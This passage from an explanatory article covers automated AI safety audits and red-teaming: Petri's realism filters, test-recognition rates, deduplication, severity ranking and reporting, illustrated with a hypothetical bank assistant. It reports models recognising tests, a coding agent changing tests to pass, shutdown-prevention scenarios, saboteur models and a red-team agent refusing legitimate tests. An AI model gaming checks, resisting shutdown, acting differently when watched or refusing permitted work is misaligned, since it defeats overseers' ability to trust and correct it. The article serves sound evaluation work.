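The filter is supposed to keep unusual details that the test needs. If the bank wants to know whether its assistant abuses the power to issue unlimited refunds, the assistant has to have that power, however unusual it looks. Anthropic calls clues of this kind task-driven. It uses the term environment-driven for clues that are mistakes in the simulation, such as an account balance that changes for no reason between two messages. Anthropic admits that the boundary is not always clear and that the filter sometimes removes too much or too little.

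The developers also rewrote many of the seeds with more background so the generator had less to make up. For the Claude models, the median reduction in cases where the target wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested was 37.2% with the filter alone, 21.7% with the new seeds alone, and 47.3% with both. Anthropic expects unstated recognition of tests to fall as well but has no concrete evidence of how much.

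When the tests became more realistic, rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the developers found that this was likely because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and sat among ordinary material, so some models never noticed them. If the bank hides a memo about unchecked refunds among 30 routine documents and the assistant never opens it, a low misconduct score for that transcript isn't evidence of good behaviour, and the bank should record the result separately.

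Meridian Labs now develops Petri with the red team of the UK government's AI Security Institute. The documentation for the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions. The realism filter is off by default. When it is on, the default minimum realism score is 0.6, which users can change. A higher minimum should remove more signs that a scenario is a test, but it also makes the generator more likely to tone down the unusual circumstances that the test may need. Anyone comparing two Petri audits therefore needs to know whether the filter was on and at what threshold.

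### Does more realism change the results?

To study this, researchers need a measure of realism for whole conversations, which the perplexity score in *Jailbreak-Zero* doesn't provide. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, show a judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. They repeat this with many real transcripts:

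realism win rate = comparisons in which the judge picks the audit / all comparisons

A judge that guessed would give a win rate of about 50%. Judging one transcript at a time worked less well, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently classified real coding sessions as tests.

Kissane and colleagues used five scenarios in which a coding agent has to fix a bug without changing the program's tests, even though no correct fix could pass one of them. An agent that changes that test anyway has committed a reward hack, meaning it appears to succeed without doing the task. The win rate was 4.6% with standard Petri and rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the generator real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its scenarios from.

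Despite this large improvement, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 hacked the tests did not change significantly. The model may behave the same way whether or not a test looks real. But each condition had only 50 audits, so if about half contained a hack, a difference of less than roughly 20 percentage points could easily be chance. Kissane and colleagues also suggest a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real or a test, and a win rate of 32.8% is still well short of 50%.

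Real materials help less when the situation itself is suspicious. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. A more detailed and plausible seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials to that seed raised it only to 19.3%. The judge was also more suspicious of real conversations when they involved harmful requests. A low win rate for a shutdown test is therefore partly due to how rare such situations are, which making the test more realistic can't change.

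Better individual messages don't seem to be enough either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to improve tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Researchers gave Petri's generator a model that imitates real users' messages. The win rate for the opening message rose from 23% to 47%, close to what guessing would give, but whole conversations became no more realistic. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%, but still cited harmful subjects and stories that developed too neatly. A filter that checks one message at a time could easily miss an overly neat story.

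Critique refinement, a more compute-intensive method from later in 2026, revises each step before adding it to the test. The generator drafts a message or tool result, the target comments on how realistic it looks, and the generator revises it. The target then chooses between the new draft and the best earlier one. This roughly tripled the win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though it remained below 50%. With the more realistic tests, scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for the two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5.

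The researchers also used a similar amount of computing power to run longer audits of the two Claude models, with more rewinding and more attempts. The worst of these attempts showed more concerning behaviour than the carefully revised conversations, but the audits were less realistic. Extra attempts are probably the better use of computing power for a tester who wants to find as many failures as possible in current models. Realism matters more when a developer wants to treat good behaviour as evidence of safety.

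### What system cards report

Anthropic says Petri has been part of the safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The system card for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". Besides the audit, Anthropic's system cards include evidence from reports of pilot use, automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company, and a review of training data.

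The audits have grown considerably. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, is the source of the figures for that model and also reports that people wrote the scenarios by hand.

| Audit | Seeds | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Petri pilot, 2025 | 111 | 555 for each model |
| Petri 2.0, 2026 | 181 | 362 for each model |
| Blind test with saboteurs, 2026 | about 700 | about 2,100 |
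| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | about 1,150 | 2,300 for each model |

These numbers count tests rather than transcripts that a person read, and the blind test showed how much an audit's findings can depend on that reading. A large total also doesn't guarantee many chances to see a particular failure. Suppose only five of the 1,150 scenarios could provoke it, and the target fails in 10% of those conversations. With two conversations per scenario, the audit has ten chances, and there is a 35% probability that the failure never appears.

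A better score than the previous model's is also hard to interpret alone, because the new model may behave better or may just be better at recognising tests. Anthropic raised this problem about Claude Sonnet 4.5 and thought the model's scores in the more extreme scenarios slightly underestimated its misbehaviour.

Developers also have a stake in the result, and Anthropic often uses its own models as generator and judge. It has checked for one kind of bias by telling Claude judges that Claude had written a transcript. *Section 4b*, another part of the outside summary, reports that this changed the scores that Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 gave by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism. This is reassuring about the effect of the label, but it doesn't rule out a blind spot shared by a Claude judge and a Claude target, which could exist even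 if neither knew who wrote the transcript.

Outsiders can run Petri on any model they can access, and the UK AI Security Institute used an early version in its own tests of Sonnet 4.5. They can use it to check a developer's comparisons using different seeds and judges. It would be much harder for them to check whether an audit can catch a model that conceals its aims, because they would need a model known to do so. The saboteurs in Anthropic's blind test didn't try to hide, so success in that test can't show that an audit would catch one that did.

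## How evaluators remove duplicates, rank findings and spend review time

One person can now run more tests in an afternoon than they could read in a working week. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent from their security company, Dreadnode. An operator states the goals in plain language, and the agent chooses attacks, runs them and scores the replies. They tried it on Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in 2025. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks on 68 harmful goals and reported 573 findings, rating 232 critical. At five minutes each, the findings would take about 48 hours to read.

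Dreadnode reports an attack success rate of 85% (573 of 674 attacks). But its own breakdown counts 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so the model complied at least in part with only 421 attacks, or 62%. The difference between 573 and 421 is 152, which is also the number of findings rated low in severity, so the 85% seems to count 152 refusals as successes. The same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi, wrote the attacks and judged them. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* warns that such results can include artefacts of the scoring, and argues that deciding which findings matter becomes the valuable skill.

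Evaluators can turn several hundred flags into a list of repairs by checking scope, repeating the tests, grouping duplicates, scoring severity, having people review what remains, and retesting after a fix. *AI security testing*, a guide from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), puts the later steps in a similar order. Each step saves reading time, but evaluators can discard a real failure at nearly every one.

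### Checking scope

A scope check removes results unrelated to the rules under test, such as the bank assistant's lasagne recipe. The check is quick because a reviewer can often do it from the prompt alone.

At this stage, Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and other organisations, deliberately hides the reply from graders until they have scored what the user asked for. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), the company's own account from November 2026, explains that otherwise the same request looks innocent when the answer is harmless and malicious when it is dangerous. A reviewer at the bank would decide whether a prompt asks for a forbidden refund before finding out whether the assistant promised one. This should also catch many prompts that have lost their original intent, a problem that caused about half of LEST's flags.

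Among real failures, a strict filter is most likely to delete those that nobody thought to write a rule about. If the assistant encourages a customer in debt to gamble, it has broken none of the bank's five rules, so the filter would delete the result. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's red team, describes the discovery of new kinds of harm as one of the main differences between red-teaming and benchmarking. Keeping out-of-scope failures in a separate list for someone to skim would still allow evaluators to discover new kinds of harm.

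Microsoft's team also narrows the scope before a run begins. It starts from plausible harms and works backward to the attacks that might cause them. It also considers what the model can do. For example, a small model that can't read base64 hardly needs testing with instructions encoded in it.

### Repeating the test and the verdict

A flag can arise by chance, either because the target gave an unusual reply or because the judge gave an unusual verdict on an ordinary one. Evaluators can check the target by resending the prompt, and the judge by having it reassess the same reply.

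*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that classifying prompts from a single reply gets 7.6% of them wrong, and recommends at least three replies per prompt. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes calling the judge repeatedly and counting a reply as a jailbreak only if every call flags it. If a judge wrongly flags a borderline but acceptable reply 30% of the time, five independent calls would all flag it only 0.2% of the time. But a subtle real failure that the judge flags 80% of the time would be counted only 33% of the time.

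Repeating a test doesn't correct a mistake the judge always makes, and more replies give a faulty check more chances to go wrong. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the researchers sent each unchanged request several times. The success rate appeared to be 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases, but it was 50% when the model Qwen3 assessed the answers.

Repeating the test can also lead evaluators to discard real but infrequent failures. If the bank's assistant reveals another customer's details one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that five more attempts won't reproduce the failure. Evaluators who kept only failures seen in at least three of the five attempts would keep this one less than 1% of the time, even though the bank would want to know about it.

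Repeats therefore seem more useful for estimating how likely a failure is than for deciding whether it counts. Bullwinkel and colleagues give estimating this likelihood as one reason for testing at scale. In a test for gender bias, for example, Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

### Grouping by wording, meaning and cause

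The bank's 65 confirmed failures came down to 20 once reviewers had merged the repeats, but the number depends on what they treat as a repeat. Suppose five customers get something they shouldn't:

- Anna says a branch manager approved a refund of her overdraft fee, and the assistant promises it.
- Ben sends the same message under his own name.
- Carla makes the same claim in completely different words.
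- Dev just asks for his overdraft fee back, and the assistant promises it because it has misread the fee policy.
- Ewa says a branch manager approved her request for another customer's address, and the assistant provides it.

Grouping by wording merges Anna and Ben and leaves four groups. A program can do this quickly by counting shared words, but it misses paraphrases. The threshold also matters. Stricter settings of LEST's filter, for example, began to remove whole seeds.

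Grouping by meaning, usually by comparing embeddings, would probably put the four refund requests together and Ewa's in a separate group. Grouping by cause puts Anna, Ben, Carla and Ewa together, since they all succeeded because the assistant believed an unverified claim of authority. Dev's goes in a separate group because that refund came from the misread policy.

An engineer wants the cases grouped by cause. If reviewers group them by meaning and read only Anna's case from the refund group, the engineer may stop the assistant from trusting claims about managers but leave Dev's failure unfixed. Reviewers might also treat Ewa's case as a separate problem when the same repair would fix it.

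Finding causes takes more work, partly because evaluators can rarely tell from a model's reply why it failed. *Beyond True or False* (2026) studies language models' reports on software vulnerabilities. People examined flawed reasoning in a sample of 400 cases and listed 12 kinds of mistake. After the researchers checked GPT-5's labels against experts', GPT-5 sorted the remaining failures using that list. This makes large collections manageable, but mistakes that don't fit the list may be forced into one of its 12 categories. The study also found that many failures came from broken logic across several dependent steps, so some failures may not have a single cause to group by.

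### How 57,142 crashes came from a handful of bugs

Software testers had the same trouble with fuzzers, which automatically remove duplicates and report the remaining crashes as "unique". *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees and colleagues, 2018) describes an unusually thorough check of which bugs caused those crashes.

The researchers ran two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, on an old version of a small program called cxxfilt and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that counted as unique. Developers had since repaired most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 versions from the program's later history and ran every input on every version. If an input stopped crashing the program after a repair, they attributed it to the bug that the repair fixed. They also read each of these repairs to see whether it fixed more than one bug, and split one repair into five.

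All but about 100 of the inputs came from nine bugs, and three of those bugs accounted for 98% of the total. AFL treats a crash as new if the program took a step that no earlier crash had taken, or skipped one that they had all taken. AFL therefore counts a bug many times if the program can reach it by many routes. Some duplicates also remained because AFL removed them only within each 24-hour run and the researchers added the runs together. Even so, the number of unique crashes in a run was at best weakly related to the number of bugs. AFLFast found many more unique crashes than AFL but only slightly more bugs, and the difference in bugs could have been due to chance.

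Stack hashing, another common method, groups crashes by the last few function calls before the program failed. Using the last three calls, it produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, far fewer than 57,000 but still about 66 times the number of bugs.

More worryingly, about 16% of the groups contained crashes from more than one bug. One bug had caused only two crashes, and each was grouped with crashes from other bugs, so an engineer who kept one example from each group could have missed that bug. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a coarse hash that uses only function names is likely to merge different crashes, while one that includes line numbers is more precise. But a finer hash also splits one bug's crashes across more groups, so changing the level of detail doesn't solve the problem.

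Klees and colleagues studied duplicates in only one program, so the ratios may be very different elsewhere. Even so, a tool's count of unique AI failures can be wrong by orders of magnitude, and the smallest groups may contain failures that appear nowhere else.

The bank could use the same method by repairing one weakness, sending all 65 failing prompts again several times, and grouping together the failures that stop. The results would be harder to interpret than they were for cxxfilt. If the repair tells the assistant never to discuss refunds, every refund failure will stop, whatever its cause. The effects of retraining a model are even harder to interpret because retraining can change many behaviours at once.

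Evaluators who group similar flags before anyone has reviewed them can also miss real failures. Suppose a group of 12 flags contains ten false alarms and two real failures. A reviewer who reads one flag at random and dismisses the group if it is a false alarm will miss both failures 83% of the time. Reading three, and dismissing the group only if all three are false alarms, lowers this to 55%. If a group looks mixed, splitting it is safer than relying on one example.

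### Scoring severity

Severity scoring helps reviewers set aside trivial failures, but a bad scale can rank serious ones too low. Dreadnode's tool sets severity from the goal's category and a score for how fully the target complied. In all five security categories, a score of at least 0.9 makes a finding critical. The highest rating in the bias category is "high", which a job description in gendered language received. The tool uses the category instead of assessing how much damage a particular reply could do, so people can change the ratings afterwards.

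Oathout and colleagues object to scoring by topic because an explanation of ransomware and working ransomware share a topic, but only the working version can lock a hospital's files. Their graders score the request, then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, measured by what the user would still have to supply. The two scores together give the finding one of three levels. If the model writes a working vulnerability scanner, the finding is medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a target.

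Evaluators also score the conversation as a whole, because three partial answers may add up to a working tool. If they scored each reply separately, they might rate all three low and miss the most serious failure in the run.

Severity also depends on who triggers the failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately. Many automated tools test only for attacks, so their severity scales may not account for this difference. A bank should probably worry more about bad tax advice after an innocent question than about the same advice after 20 messages of manipulation.

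### Deciding what comes first

Reviewers and engineers who can't deal with everything need an order. The simplest is severity first, which starts with the failure that would do the most damage if it happened once. Ranking by expected harm also considers how often it will happen:

expected harm = severity × likelihood × exposure

Here severity is how much harm one failure causes, likelihood is the chance that the assistant fails when the situation arises, and exposure is how often the situation arises. The table applies both rules to five invented findings about the bank's assistant.

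| Finding | Cost each time | Likelihood | Situations a month | Expected harm a month | Rank by severity | Rank by expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals another customer's details | £20,000 | 2% | 5 | £2,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Fails to pass on a formal complaint | £600 | 5% | 150 | £4,500 | 2 | 3 |
| Gives wrong tax advice | £400 | 10% | 200 | £8,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Promises a forbidden overdraft refund | £35 | 30% | 1,000 | £10,500 | 4 | 1 |
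| Quotes an old card-replacement fee | £5 | 50% | 400 | £1,000 | 5 | 5 |

The overdraft refund problem rises from fourth to first, and the leak of customers' details falls from first to fourth. If the estimates are right, fixing the refund problem first saves the most money.

These estimates may well be wrong. If the 2% likelihood for the leak comes from one failure in 50 repeats, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. The expected harm could be from about £50 to just over £10,600 a month, which would put the leak anywhere from last to first. Exposure can also change quickly when someone has a reason to exploit a failure. If the trick spreads online and 50 people a month try it instead of five, the leak moves to the top. Ranking by severity first is cruder, but it doesn't depend on guesses about what attackers will do.

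Reviewing new kinds of failure first makes sense when engineers already know about the common ones, but a known failure may still be the worst. The 47 vulnerabilities that Wei and colleagues validated included 21 of high severity and 12 new attack patterns, so someone who read only the new ones would have skipped at least nine high-severity vulnerabilities. This order can also send reviewers to false alarms, because a judge's odd mistakes can look new.

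Evaluators can instead set a quota for each category. With time to read ten findings, the bank could take the top two under each of its five rules. This stops refunds from filling the whole list, but it leaves out the third-worst refund failure even if that is worse than any tax failure. Evaluators also need a plan for categories with no findings. They could use those places to read some of the replies that the judge passed in the same category.

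### Reading what the judge flagged and what it passed

Human review removes false alarms if the reviewer can recognise them. A reviewer without the right knowledge may also reject a real failure because it looks harmless. Microsoft's team found that language models judge simple questions well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. The team has brought in specialists for content that neither it nor a model could assess.

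Language, culture and the reviewer's state of mind can also matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that red-teamers may see a lot of disturbing material and need to be able to stop when necessary. Limiting this exposure is a good reason, apart from cost, to keep the list of outputs to review short.

Most review time goes to flagged results, and reading the highest scores first worked well in Anthropic's blind test with saboteurs. But reviewers who read only flags can't tell how much the judge missed. In the earlier run of 10,000 attempts, the judge flagged 585 replies and passed 9,415. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 of the passed replies, chosen at random, and finds no failures. If a share *m* of the passed replies are failures, the chance of this is

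(1 − *m*)^300

which falls to 5% when *m* is about 1%. At 95% confidence, then, up to about 1% of the passed replies could still be failures, or some 94 cases. The judge correctly flagged 90, so the reviewer can't rule out that it missed more than half of all the failures.

In that example, the judge had missed ten failures. A random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 73% of the time, so reviewers would most likely find nothing even though failures remain. Ruling out ten or more missed failures would take about 2,400 readings, or 200 hours. The 300 readings take 25 hours and mainly protect against a judge that misses many failures.

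Spreading the sample across categories can help. If all ten missed failures are among 500 passed replies about tax, and the reviewer reads 60 replies for each of the bank's five rules, the chance of finding at least one rises from 27% to 72%. The reviewer must weight the results by the size of each category before estimating a total, and spreading the sample helps little if the missed failures are spread evenly.

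Accounts from Dreadnode, Microsoft and Scale AI describe what teams do with their results, but they don't establish which way of sorting finds the most real failures. To find that out, someone would have to apply several methods to the same results and check what each one discarded. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that Dreadnode's agent had not yet been formally compared with expert human testers either.

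### Retesting after a fix

Evaluators retest failures so they can remove repaired ones from the list, but they can easily remove unrepaired ones too. If an unrepaired assistant fails on a prompt 20% of the time, it will still pass five retests in a row 33% of the time. It takes 14 retests to bring that chance below 5%.

A repair may also block only the wording that testers reported. Evaluators can use the discarded duplicates to check for this. For example, the bank can repair the assistant using Anna's message and then retest it with Carla's version, which the engineers never saw.

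OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) describes eight phases of work, ending with reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, summarized the July draft. According to that summary, testers add each confirmed attack to the automatic checks that developers run on later versions of the system, and pair it with something that helps defenders detect it.

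These checks won't reveal new problems caused by the repair. Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks. One common risk is that the model starts refusing reasonable requests. Scale AI looks for this by writing four versions of a request on the same topic and checking that the model becomes more cautious only as the request becomes more dangerous. The bank's retest should include customers who really are owed a refund.

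### What a report should state

A reader can't interpret "573 findings" or "85%" without knowing how the testers arrived at them. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, and they offer a bank of questions to guide future work. Five facts would make most automated results much easier to judge.

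Readers first need to know the budget, which includes the number of prompts, the attempts on each, and the calls to the generator and judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing only the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. The researchers therefore ask for records of individual attempts and for failure rates at several budgets.

The report should also give the number of duplicates removed and the rule for removing them, because a different rule can produce a very different count. It should base precision on an audit of flagged results, and state how many results people read and how they chose them. OWASP's advice to buyers treats human verification of high-severity findings as a basic expectation, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026). NeuralTrust lists the false-positive rate and recall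 among the manual's measures. Measuring recall also requires reading some of the replies that passed.

Evaluators need to report unscored cases separately, because they are easily confused with scored ones. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs of automated attacks on one deliberately weak system. In the first draft, the researchers confused the models' behavior with errors at the companies hosting them, such as overloaded servers, and they had to reclassify the runs.

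The report should also include categories with few or no tests. OWASP advises buyers to treat vague claims of complete coverage as a warning sign. Gaps can also be unintentional. Dheekonda says that Dreadnode's agent sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because its underlying model classifies the operator's goal as harmful. A category might then have no findings because the agent never tested it.

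A report on the bank's run of 1,000 cases needs only a few sentences. The testers sent each prompt once, and 40 prompts produced no reply to score. The judge flagged 120 replies. Reviewers read all of them and confirmed 65 as failures, a precision of 54%. Removing 45 repeats left 20 distinct failures. Nobody read the 840 replies that the judge passed, so the number of missed failures is unknown. Only four prompts tested whether the assistant passes complaints on.
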